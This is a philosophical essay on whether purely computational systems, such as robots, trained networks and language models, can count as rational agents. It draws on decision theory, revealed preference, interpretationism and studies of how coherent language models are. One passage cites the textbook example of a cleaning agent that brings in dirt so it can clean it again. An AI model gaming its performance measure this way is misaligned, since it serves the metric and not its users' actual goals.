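# Can machines that only compute be rational agents?

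## What are a rational agent and a purely computational system?

In philosophy, a rational agent is a being that acts on reasons and whose beliefs and choices others can fairly judge by standards of reason, for example as sound, hasty or muddled. Textbooks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the term more broadly for any system that picks the action with the best expected result. Computers can clearly fit the AI definition, at least roughly, but whether they can fit the philosophical one is disputed. Some philosophers argue that they can't, because a rational agent must be able to reason badly, and a program, which always follows its rules, cannot. Two rival accounts don't require the ability to reason badly. On one, a consistent pattern of reasoning and choice is enough for rational agency, and on the other, the ability to think logically is enough, even in a being that seldom uses it.

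### Rational, irrational and arational

A nurse wants to warm a patient's cold room. She knows the heater works, so she turns it on, which is rational. Her colleague, at the end of a double shift, also wants the room warmer, but he opens the window to warm it even though he knows the air outside is freezing. He has acted irrationally. A thermostat in the room switches the heating on whenever the temperature falls below 19 degrees. Its behaviour suits the situation as well as the first nurse's does, but nobody would call it sensible. If its contacts stuck and the heating stayed off, people would say it needed repair, not that it was foolish.

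"Not rational" can mean either *arational* or *irrational*. The thermostat is arational, because standards of reason do not apply to it, just as they do not apply to a stone. The tired colleague is irrational, because the standards do apply to him and he has failed to meet them. The dispute about machines is largely about whether these standards apply to programs.

Philosophers call such a standard a norm. Unlike a law of nature, a norm still holds when someone breaks it. Physicists would have to revise their law if a stone failed to fall, but the man at the window breaks the norm without giving anyone a reason to revise it.

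### Belief and action, means and ends

Norms of reason apply to both what people believe and what they do. A belief is rational if the evidence supports it, and the usual complaint against astrology is that it lacks such support. An action or intention is rational if it makes sense given what the person wants and believes or, on a more demanding view, given what there is good reason to do. A person can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. For example, someone may believe on good evidence that smoking is harming her and still buy cigarettes after deciding to give them up.

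Way's *Instrumental Rationality* defines means-end rationality, also called instrumental rationality, as taking the necessary and effective means to one's ends. In a standard example, a person who has decided to stop smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. The definition does not require the end to be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his intention fits his desire and his belief. On theories that derive all reasons from desires, he even ought to press it, but on theories that base reasons on what is valuable, he should not pursue that end.

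Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, criticize what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine finds efficient ways to reach it. Russell himself worries that people specify objectives badly, as King Midas did, and proposes a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and so has an incentive to ask. Wright and Sparks think this is not enough, because people can want pointless or bad things. In their view, a machine that served those wants brilliantly would still not be intelligent. It would also have to respond to reasons for having one end rather than another.

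### Coherence and reasons

A second distinction cuts across the first. Some failures of reason are conflicts between a person's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a person who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike now. Each of the three may be harmless alone, but together they are incoherent, and we can tell this without knowing whether the shopping matters or how far away the shop is. Philosophers call the coherence she lacks structural rationality.

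A person can also be irrational even if their beliefs and intentions are coherent. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may be coherent in this way, but he is ignoring weighty reasons against the bet. To criticise him, we have to know something about his circumstances and what he could have known about them. He fails at substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons.

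The proviso about what he could have known is meant for cases like John Broome's, in which Lois eats fish without knowing that it carries salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is hardly irrational for missing a fact she had no way of knowing. Broome and some others conclude that rationality depends only on what is in the mind and consists entirely in coherence. Their opponents hold that rationality includes responding to reasons, but only to those that a person's evidence makes available. The second view is standard among philosophers who study belief. They consider a person who disregards her evidence irrational, even if her beliefs are coherent.

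The bicycle case is an objection to the view that coherence is simply a by-product of responding to reasons. Suppose her reasons permit the shopping trip without requiring it. Then they also permit staying off the bike, so none of her three attitudes goes against her reasons, yet together they are still incoherent. Some philosophers answer that adopting an intention changes what one has reason to do next. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, side with the objection and argue that structural rationality cannot be the same thing as responsiveness to any kind of reasons. The difference matters for machines because an engineer could test a system's coherence by comparing its stored goals and plans with one another, whereas testing its responsiveness to reasons would also require facts about the place where it works.

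### Expected utility and the hospital robot

AI adopted a means-end notion of rationality and made it precise. In *Communication Breakdown*, Kibble reports that a leading textbook defines a rational agent as an entity that perceives and acts in an environment so as to maximise the expected value of some performance measure. The textbook also ranks agents by how complex their internal workings are. A reflex agent follows if-then rules, as a thermostat does. A model-based agent also keeps a record of the state of the world. A goal-based agent acts to reach a target state, and a utility-based agent compares different ways of reaching it and prefers the better one.

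Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the chosen measure. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does *a*:

EU(*a*) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

The agent works this out for every action open to it and takes the action with the highest figure.

Consider a robot that carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward two floors up. (The numbers here are invented.) It can take a lift, which needs two minutes but jams on one trip in twenty, or a ramp, which needs eight minutes and never fails. Its designers give a two-minute delivery a utility of 100 and an eight-minute delivery 90. A jam, which strands the robot until a technician comes, gets 0. Then:

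EU(lift) = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95

EU(ramp) = 1 × 90 = 90

The robot should take the lift. If the lift jammed on more than one trip in ten, the ramp would be the better choice. Now suppose the patient is in danger, so a jam would be a disaster and the designers score it at −200. The lift is as reliable as before, but EU(lift) drops to 95 − 10 = 85, so the robot should take the ramp.

If the robot takes the lift on an ordinary day and the lift jams, it has still chosen rationally in this sense. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a pedestrian who dies in a freak accident while crossing a street. Crossing was not irrational, because rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived, and he could not have seen the accident coming. Russell and Norvig also warn that if a cleaning agent's success is measured by the amount of dirt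 it removes, a clever one will carry in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again.

The formula takes the ends as given, but its other requirements are demanding. Doyle (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, notes that the ideal requires complete and consistent preferences and probabilities. A robot with no settled preference between a late delivery and a spilled one has no utility function to maximise.

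Many writers think the definition leaves out too much to count as a definition of rationality. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality (2018)* argues that equating human rationality with consistent preferences changes the word's meaning beyond recognition, since it cuts the link with reasons and with being able to justify what one does. The paper proposes calling pure utility maximisers "ethical" agents instead, because maximising utility becomes a theory of ethics, utilitarianism, when people use it to judge conduct. That label fits poorly for a machine whose only goal is clean floors, but the objection does not depend on it. Kibble has a related doubt about programs designed to have "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions". The beliefs in such programs are data structures that represent some part of the world, and it is unclear whether the programs grasp any concepts. He cites the philosopher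 Donald Davidson, who observed that a military drone attacks its target because the people who designed and operate it have desires, not because it has any.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the field and finds that AI has no unified definition of a rational agent. MIT's *The philosophical puzzle of rational artificial intelligence* describes a course, first offered in autumn 2025, in which a computer scientist and a philosopher teach the competing definitions as an open problem.

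### Perfect rationality and limited computing power

The robot's calculation was easy because it had only two routes and two things that could happen. A real hospital has dozens of corridors, other traffic and people who step out of doorways. Calculating also takes time, which delays the medicine. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes four standards we might hold such a machine to.

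*Perfect rationality* means maximising expected utility at every instant, given the information so far. This requires thinking instantly, though not knowing everything, so no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial settings. *Calculative rationality* means eventually arriving at the choice that would have been right when the deliberation began. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. An essay on the website Edge gives the more everyday example of deciding to pull someone out of the path of a car, which is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. *Metalevel rationality* means choosing the best amount and kind of thinking for each decision, but this choice also takes computation, often more than the original problem did.

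The fourth standard, *bounded optimality*, evaluates the program that makes decisions rather than each single decision. The bounded-optimal program is the one that, of all the programs a given machine can run, does best in the environments where the machine will work. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that this standard gives designers an attainable goal, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equally good ones, must be best.

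Suppose the hospital robot can run only two programs. The first makes a full calculation before each trip and always finds the better route, but the delay reduces utility by 5 points every time. The second takes the lift unless a warning light is on. It takes almost no time, but on one trip in ten it picks the worse route and loses 10 points. The first program therefore loses 5 points a trip and the second loses an average of 1, so the second is bounded-optimal even though it will predictably choose the worse route on some trips.

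Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi credit the fourfold division to papers Russell published in 1997 and 2016, though their list has "bounded rationality" in place of the metalevel kind. Bounded rationality is an older idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people with limited time and knowledge *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. A satisficing robot that would accept any route worth 80 points, and considered the ramp first, would take the ramp without looking at the lift. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science (2026)* applies Simon's idea to today's AI agents and suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and what it can do. That seems a fairer test for real machines and people than perfect rationality, which none of them achieve.

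### What makes a system purely computational

A purely computational system is one whose every decision results from running a program or a trained network, with or without random sampling. The definition concerns how the system arrives at its behaviour, which the behaviour alone may not reveal. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the *agent function*, which pairs everything the agent might have perceived with what it then does, from the *agent program*, which produces those responses on a particular machine. Quite different programs can produce the same function, and the hospital robot could have any of three such programs.

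The first is a planner that a programmer writes by hand. It stores the probability of a jam and the utilities, applies the formula and sends the robot along the route with the higher figure. A reader of the code could point to the line where the planner compares 95 with 90.

The second is a trained network, a large array of numbers that turns camera images and other signals into a choice of route. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers over many practice trips until the robot's deliveries score well, so nobody writes the rule for choosing. The network computes its output from its input by arithmetic alone, although no line in it compares the lift with the ramp. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that human bias can enter either kind of system, through the rules people write in the first and the data people supply in the second.

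The third is a language model, a network trained to predict text, which produces an answer or an action one piece of text at a time. Given a written description of the trip, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to the word "lift" and 0.1 to "ramp". The software around it then picks one of the two at random with those probabilities, so the same description can send the robot into the lift on one trip and up the ramp on another. The random draw makes the outcome uncertain, but it is still a step in the computation.

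### The error argument

The case against counting any of these three robots as a rational agent has the following steps.

1. A rational agent is subject to norms of reason.
2. A norm applies to an agent only if error against that norm is possible for it. (This is the *error condition*. Its defenders argue, roughly, that a standard nobody could breach would only describe what happens.)
3. A purely computational system cannot break its own rules. It does what its program or network yields for the input it receives, together with any random draw. If it stops doing so, because a chip overheats, say, it has malfunctioned: something has happened to it, and it has not made an error.
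4. Only a breach of its own rules could be an error on the part of such a system. If it follows them and the result disappoints its designers or users, the error is theirs.
5. So error against the norms of reason is not possible for a purely computational system (from 3 and 4).
6. So norms of reason do not apply to it, and it is not a rational agent (from 1, 2 and 5).

If the argument is sound, the hospital robot is arational, like the thermostat. It would then be a mistake to call the robot rational when it picks the right route or irrational when it picks the wrong one. The following sections test each premise.

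## Does a consistent pattern of reasoning and choice make a system rational?

We infer what people believe and want from what they say and do, and we treat them as rational agents when their words and actions fit together well enough. Some philosophers and economists think being a rational agent requires nothing more. On their view, the hospital robot is a rational agent if its choices form the right kind of pattern, whatever produces them. If they are right, the error argument has a false premise, because a program could produce such a pattern without being able to break its own rules.

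### Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do (Strasser and Wilby, *The AI-Stance*, 2023). From the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, such as expecting an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett thought the intentional stance could suit chess computers. An opponent who knows nothing about the program can predict that it will rescue its queen by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat.

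Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the view behind this *interpretationism* and name Dennett and Donald Davidson as its leading defenders. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its complex behavior, and that its internal workings are not directly relevant. A thermostat presumably fails this test, because we can predict its behavior just as well by knowing how its switch works as by saying that it wants the room at 19 degrees.

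The computer scientist Allen Newell came to a similar view from engineering. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), he proposed a level of description above the circuits and the program, at which a computer has only goals, possible actions and knowledge. A single principle of rationality connects them: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. If we know that the hospital robot has to reach a ward and has registered that the lift is out of order, we can predict that it will take the ramp, without knowing whether a planner or a trained network controls it.

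Newell's principle works more like a law of nature than a norm. If the robot waits at the broken lift all night, we conclude that the description does not fit it and look to the program for an explanation, without having to conclude that the robot reasoned badly. So being able to predict a system this way does not by itself show that standards of reason apply to it.

### What choices reveal

Economists have defined a consistent pattern of choice precisely. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they say she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the approach from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work to a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967.

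The theorem depends on a condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the buyer chose A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. Under the axiom, a buyer whose choices reveal a preference for A over B never chooses B when A is cheaper.

Suppose a program orders gloves and masks for the hospital. One week, a box of gloves costs 2 and a box of masks costs 1. Another week, the prices are reversed.

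| Prices | Cost of 4 gloves and 2 masks | Cost of 2 gloves and 4 masks | What the program buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves 2, masks 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 gloves and 2 masks |
| Gloves 1, masks 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 gloves and 4 masks |

In the week when gloves are expensive, the program spends 10 on the glove-heavy basket although the mask-heavy one would have cost 8, which reveals a preference for the glove-heavy basket. In the week when masks are expensive, it buys the mask-heavy basket although the glove-heavy one would have been cheaper. These choices are inconsistent because no ranking of the baskets explains both, assuming the program prefers more supplies to fewer.

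Afriat proved that a finite set of such purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The function can always be chosen so that more of each good is better. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, the test is therefore complete, meaning that if a system's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show them to be inconsistent with maximising utility.

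Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how inconsistent a set of choices is. To calculate it, we count a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. In our example, the program spent 10 each time and the rejected baskets cost 8. At *e* = 1 the limit is 10, so both comparisons count and the choices conflict. Below *e* = 0.8 the limit is less than 8, so neither comparison counts and the conflict disappears. The index is the boundary value, 0.8, which means that the program's purchases would fit some goal if we overlooked the waste of a fifth of its budget.

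Passing the test shows very little about which goal a system has, because many utility functions fit the same finite set of purchases. It also doesn't show that the goal is a good one, because the index measures only structural rationality.

### When consistency comes too easily

Afriat's test can find the ordering program's choices inconsistent only because it restricts the program's utility function to boxes of gloves and masks. If utility may also depend on prices, the contradiction disappears, since the function could assign gloves more value in weeks when they are expensive.

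A utility function can also range over whole histories, meaning everything that a system ever does and everything that happens around it. If the function assigns 1 to the history in which the system does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history, the system maximises utility perfectly. The same is true of a robot that drives into the same wall all day, or of a stone. If fitting some utility function were enough for rationality, everything would be rational.

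The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related objection in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a thought experiment he published in 2011 under the name Yvain. The robot moves forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at any patch that is blue enough. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot shoots repeatedly at the hologram and ignores the projector. With a colour-inverting lens over the camera, it starts shooting yellow things. We could save the supposed goal by adding exceptions for holograms and lenses, but Alexander compares this to drawing a curve through every stray point on a graph. In his view, the robot merely executes a behaviour, and the goal belonged to its builders.

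One way to answer both objections is to restrict what counts as a goal. A goal should concern outcomes, and it should be much simpler than a list of everything the system does, so that it predicts behaviour we have not yet seen. This rules out the stone's "goal" but does not settle every case. If the hospital takes a high price as a sign of quality, buying more of whatever costs more may be sensible, and prices belong in the utility function after all. To decide such cases, we need a view of what is reasonable to care about, which consistency alone does not provide.

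An early comment on Alexander's essay suggests the further restriction that what a system does should depend on what its actions would bring about. The blue robot fails this test because it fires whether or not firing removes any blue. The hospital's planner passes, at least in a small way, because it sends the robot up the ramp if the stored probability of a jam rises far enough. But another reader, Wei Dai, imagined a robot that chooses actions by their results, which it predicts from a crude map of coloured squares on which any blue square it shoots will change colour. This robot would also shoot pointlessly at the hologram. Although it has a goal and a false belief and Alexander's robot has neither, the two behave the same way in that room. We would have to watch them in many other rooms to tell them apart by behaviour.

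### Look-up tables, wasps and new situations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, so observing the behaviour can never be enough to establish that a system is intelligent. He described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a fixed length, say an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as consistent and apt as a thoughtful person's, but the people who compiled the conversations did all the thinking.

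Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of replies would be too long. If a conversation had 100 turns and only 1,000 sensible things to say at each, the list would need 10³⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Defenders of the pattern view can therefore say that any system that could actually exist must work out its answers to keep up a good pattern for long. Block can reply that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because the pattern view claims that rationality consists in the pattern. His reply seems right to me as a point about definitions, but the pattern is still good evidence about real machines.

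Davidson required a more demanding pattern. As Strasser and Wilby explain, he held that nobody can have a single belief on its own. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. Without such beliefs, "pouring coffee" would not describe what she is trying to do. On this account, a rational agent needs a whole web of beliefs that mostly fit together, and the blue robot, which has no beliefs about projectors or lenses, falls far short of that.

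Strasser and Wilby think that Davidson draws the line too sharply. Infants and many animals seem to act together with others without having any such web, and children presumably acquire theirs gradually. For machines, they propose an intermediate position, on which the intentional stance works only within the domain that a machine's designers had in mind. A chess computer, for example, defends its queen sensibly but does not respond to a fire in the building.

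Writers on the mind often illustrate this kind of limit with the digger wasp, whose apparent prudence turns out to be a fixed routine. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she did this forty times in a row.

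In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer checked the original sources and found that the usual account leaves out contrary evidence. Jean-Henri Fabre, the naturalist who made the famous observation, also reported that wasps from another colony gave up the routine after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. The famous case still illustrates how a pattern can break down, but it is weak evidence that wasps are mindless. It also shows how easily people can treat one striking failure as a substitute for a proper range of tests.

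Goldstein and Levinstein describe tests of this sort on trained networks. In one, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Every game begins with one of four moves, and the researchers left out all the games that began with one of the four. The network played the omitted games as well as it played the others. A look-up table could not have done this, because it would have had no entries for the omitted games.

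### What must lie behind the pattern

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that computers are not agents, however clever their output, because they cannot think of themselves in the first person. Baker held that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming an intention requires this ability.

Her main example is a New York millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads about the missing millionaire and comes to believe that J. Johnson is rich, without believing that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's businesses have collapsed. He now believes "I am rich" and "J. Johnson is poor", without realizing that both beliefs are about the same man. First-person beliefs are therefore different from beliefs about someone who happens to be oneself. Intentions require first-person beliefs, because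 a man who intends to go home must think that *he* will go, not just that someone fitting his description will.

Baker gives two reasons why computers can't have such thoughts. First, no rule leads from facts about a person to the realisation "that's me", so no programmer could write one. Second, a person who says "I" cannot mean someone else by mistake, but a computer could print "I" while systematically reporting the state of a different computer, because its "I" is just another name.

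The first reason has less force against trained networks, which acquire many abilities that nobody wrote rules for. The second concerns how a machine uses a word, which may tell us little about how it guides its actions. When the hospital robot's camera detects a trolley two metres ahead, the robot brakes without having to work out which robot the trolley is in front of. It uses no name for itself, so it cannot apply that name to the wrong machine. Baker could answer that the robot has no perspective at all. But she also holds that nobody can list observable conditions sufficient for a first-person perspective, so it is hard to see what evidence could settle this. Her conclusion also concerns only full agency, and she accepts that dogs do things intentionally in a weaker sense.

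Goldstein and Levinstein instead collect the conditions that existing theories place on beliefs and desires, and check whether language models meet them. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. In the Othello experiment, a separate program that read only the network's internal activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, even though the network had never been shown a board.

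They find the evidence on desires much less clear. Language models that write software break a task into parts, test their work and revise plans that fail, which is easy to describe as pursuing a goal. But the goal comes from the user's instructions, and many such systems start each session with no memory of the last. The most serious difficulty, in their view, is that a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as serving any one aim. In response, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate, short-lived agent with its own goals, or that a steady aim such as pleasing the user might lie behind the varied behaviour.

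Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a network could settle the matter, even though researchers can inspect a network far more thoroughly than a brain. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent. Acceptance and belief both guide action and fit in with other thoughts, so an internal signal that tracks what a model treats as true could reflect either. We tell them apart in people by changing the evidence and the stakes and seeing what shifts, and Friedman and Duede think the same is true of models. If so, inspection can supplement the study of behaviour across many situations but cannot replace it.

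### Which language models ought to be coherent?

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. Their answer depends on what beliefs are for. A state counts as a belief only if it is supposed to meet the standard of truth. For example, if I am not a chef, it is a mistake to believe that I am one, but not to imagine it.

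Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Its internal states are supposed to help it predict what comes next, and a false representation that does this well is not defective. We also shouldn't expect the model to be coherent, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions. They conclude that such a model is arational. Most models that people use have had further training, in which human raters reward good answers. Hofweber and colleagues hold that if the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become the standard for the model's internal states. Those states can then be beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them.

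Strength of belief needs a measure, since a language model's probabilities concern words and not facts. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model whether a claim is true and compare the probabilities of its possible replies:

strength of belief = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose we ask whether the lift is working. Replies that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", have a total probability of 0.6, and replies that disagree have 0.2. We ignore the remaining 0.2, which belongs to replies that do neither, so the strength of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

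Suppose the same method gives 0.40 for the claim that the lift is *not* working. The two figures should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. A model that bet on these figures would pay 75 for a ticket worth 100 if the lift works and 40 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't. It would spend 115 and get back 100 whatever happened.

Hofweber and colleagues instead argue from accuracy. We can score a set of beliefs by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding up the results, so that lower is better. Confidence of 0.75 that the lift works and 0.40 that it doesn't scores about 0.223 if it works and 0.923 if it doesn't. The coherent pair 0.675 and 0.325 scores better in both cases, at about 0.211 and 0.911. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case,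 so any system whose beliefs are supposed to be true ought to be coherent.

This account would weaken the error argument, because a model could do exactly what its network yields and still hold a belief that fails the standard for beliefs. But the account depends on training being able to give a model that standard, and Hofweber and colleagues admit that this is difficult because raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true. Their measure also fails for a model that lies. And when a present model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to meet the standard for beliefs or has correctly predicted contradictory text.

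### How consistent are present models?

Even old models do well on simple purchases. Andrews reports a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in four kinds of task. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each, higher than people achieve in similar experiments. He adds that the model had limited opportunity to go wrong with only two goods and few budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also notes that it is debatable whether a written prompt is really a budget.

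Broader tests give more mixed results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check!*, gave models of the GPT-4o and Llama 2 generations a large set of questionnaires, puzzles and games, and found generally high rationality, especially in larger models. But some of the questionnaires ask respondents to describe their own habits of thought, and a model's description of itself may not match what it does. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests choices directly. A model fails one test if it changes its answer when the two options swap places, and another if its preference between two lotteries reverses when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Andrews summarises the result as widespread violations, with far fewer in models that reason at length before answering.

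Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. Their preferences were almost perfectly transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C almost always preferred A to C. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third investment plainly worse than the other two, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when it favours two options almost equally.

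Moral choices were less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each about a breach of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which breach was worse. The stories covered seven principles. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer before the model had done any reasoning.

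In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. In another test, 13 sets were consistent with a model drawing on several rankings at once.

These figures are closer to Buchanan and Foster's than they look. Seven principles form 35 groups of three, and a set fails if even one group is circular. If each group had a 99% chance of being consistent, independently of the others, only about 70% of sets would pass. The effect of presentation order is harder to explain away. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which story came first, and in 26 pairs the ranking or the inconsistencies changed. In one case, the model Grok ranked a breach as the worst of the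 seven, then as the second least bad after the stories swapped places.

Pooling each model's answers across the 12 sets hid all this. Four of the five models showed a clear pooled ranking that resembled the typical human one, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. The order of options also sways people's moral choices, so these results don't show that models fall short of a standard that people meet. Wasson and colleagues also note that models that reason before answering may reach different conclusions. Whether a model acts on its own ranking is a separate question.

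A defender of the pattern view could follow Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion and treat each conversation as a separate agent. Grok's two rankings would then belong to two agents, each consistent in itself. But this comes close to the trick with whole histories. If every change of wording creates a new agent, no two choices can contradict each other, and consistency is automatic.

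## Is it enough to be able to think logically?

People contradict themselves, fall for bad arguments and sleep for about a third of their lives, yet we still regard them as rational agents. A natural explanation is that people can think logically, even when they don't. Consistent choices can't fully explain it, because many people's choices aren't consistent. If the ability to think logically is what makes people rational agents, a program with the same ability would also be one, whether or not it could break its own rules.

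An ability account must say what a system still has when it isn't doing anything. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, defines a rational agent as one that can act rationally, but then asks only whether its actions are consistent with some piece of reasoning, whatever goes on inside it. Laukyte accepts that even a thermostat may pass this test. Although the definition uses the word "can", it amounts to the pattern view.

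### Aristotle's levels of potential

The definition of human beings as rational animals goes back to Aristotle. It covers foolish people as well as wise ones, because it concerns the ability to make rational choices, whether or not people make them.

In *De Anima*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can know grammar. An untaught child knows it only in the sense that she is the kind of creature that can learn it. A scribe who has learned it knows it even while he is asleep, and when he reads a letter aloud, he is using that knowledge. Learning has to change the child before she can use grammar, but the sleeping scribe only has to wake up, and he can then use it whenever he likes unless something prevents him.

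Language models seem to go through similar stages. Before training, a network's numbers are random and its output is gibberish, but the network could learn. After training, the numbers may be stored on a disk with no computer running them. When a user sends a question, a computer runs the network to produce an answer.

The comparison fails in several ways. A healthy child will normally grow up to reason, whereas an untrained network has no tendency to develop in any particular direction. If engineers trained it on strings of random letters, it would learn no logic. The scribe can wake up and start reading on his own, but a network stored on a disk can't start itself. Even a running network may be like the sleeping scribe, because it may use no logic while it writes a birthday poem.

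We can learn some of a language model's limits before it is trained. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that mathematical proofs set limits on what the transformer, the usual design of language model, can compute. But they also warn against inferring that a model can't reason because its first training only rewarded it for predicting text. The network may do more than that training rewarded, so we have to study the trained network to find out what it can do.

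### Which potential counts?

A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that draws logical conclusions. If the potential to acquire this ability were enough, an office laptop used only to print invoices would already be a rational agent. That would make rational agency as easy to attain as the utility functions over whole histories did. If an agent had to be using the ability, people would stop being rational agents whenever they fell asleep. The account must therefore require the kind of potential the sleeping scribe has, which is an ability already acquired but not in use.

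This has an awkward result for newborn babies, who have not yet learned to reason. Followers of Aristotle can reply that a baby belongs to a rational kind and will normally develop the ability to reason. They don't have to say the same of the laptop, because nothing in a computer's nature leads it to acquire a logic program.

Now suppose someone installs the logic program. The laptop can now draw conclusions faster and more accurately than most people, yet few of us would call it a rational agent. It has no beliefs for its conclusions to change, and it doesn't act on those conclusions. So being able to derive one sentence from another isn't enough. That ability also has to affect what the system believes and does.

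### Why logical perfection is too much to ask

How much logic must an agent be capable of? The standard logic of knowledge gives an extreme answer. If K*A* means "the agent knows *A*", it contains this axiom and this rule:

K(if *A* then *B*) → (if K*A* then K*B*)

If *A* is a theorem, so is K*A*.

Together, these assumptions imply that the agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. For example, anyone who accepted the usual axioms of mathematics would at once know Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove.

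No physical machine could meet this standard either. Suppose a robot checked whether 100 of its beliefs were consistent by trying every combination of true and false for the 100 basic claims they were built from. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion billion combinations a second, the check would take about 40,000 years. Other methods are much faster in many cases, but no known method is fast in all cases.

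An obvious remedy is to assume that agents draw only the easy conclusions. *Reasoning About Rational, But Not Logically Omniscient, Agents* (Duc, 1997) argues that this still asks too much, because a person can know *A*, and know that if *A* then *B*, without ever concluding *B*. The remedy also makes the agent look ignorant, since we remove more and more of its logic to make it realistic. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (Rasmussen, 2015) says that a good theory must describe agents who are not omniscient but are still moderately competent at logic.

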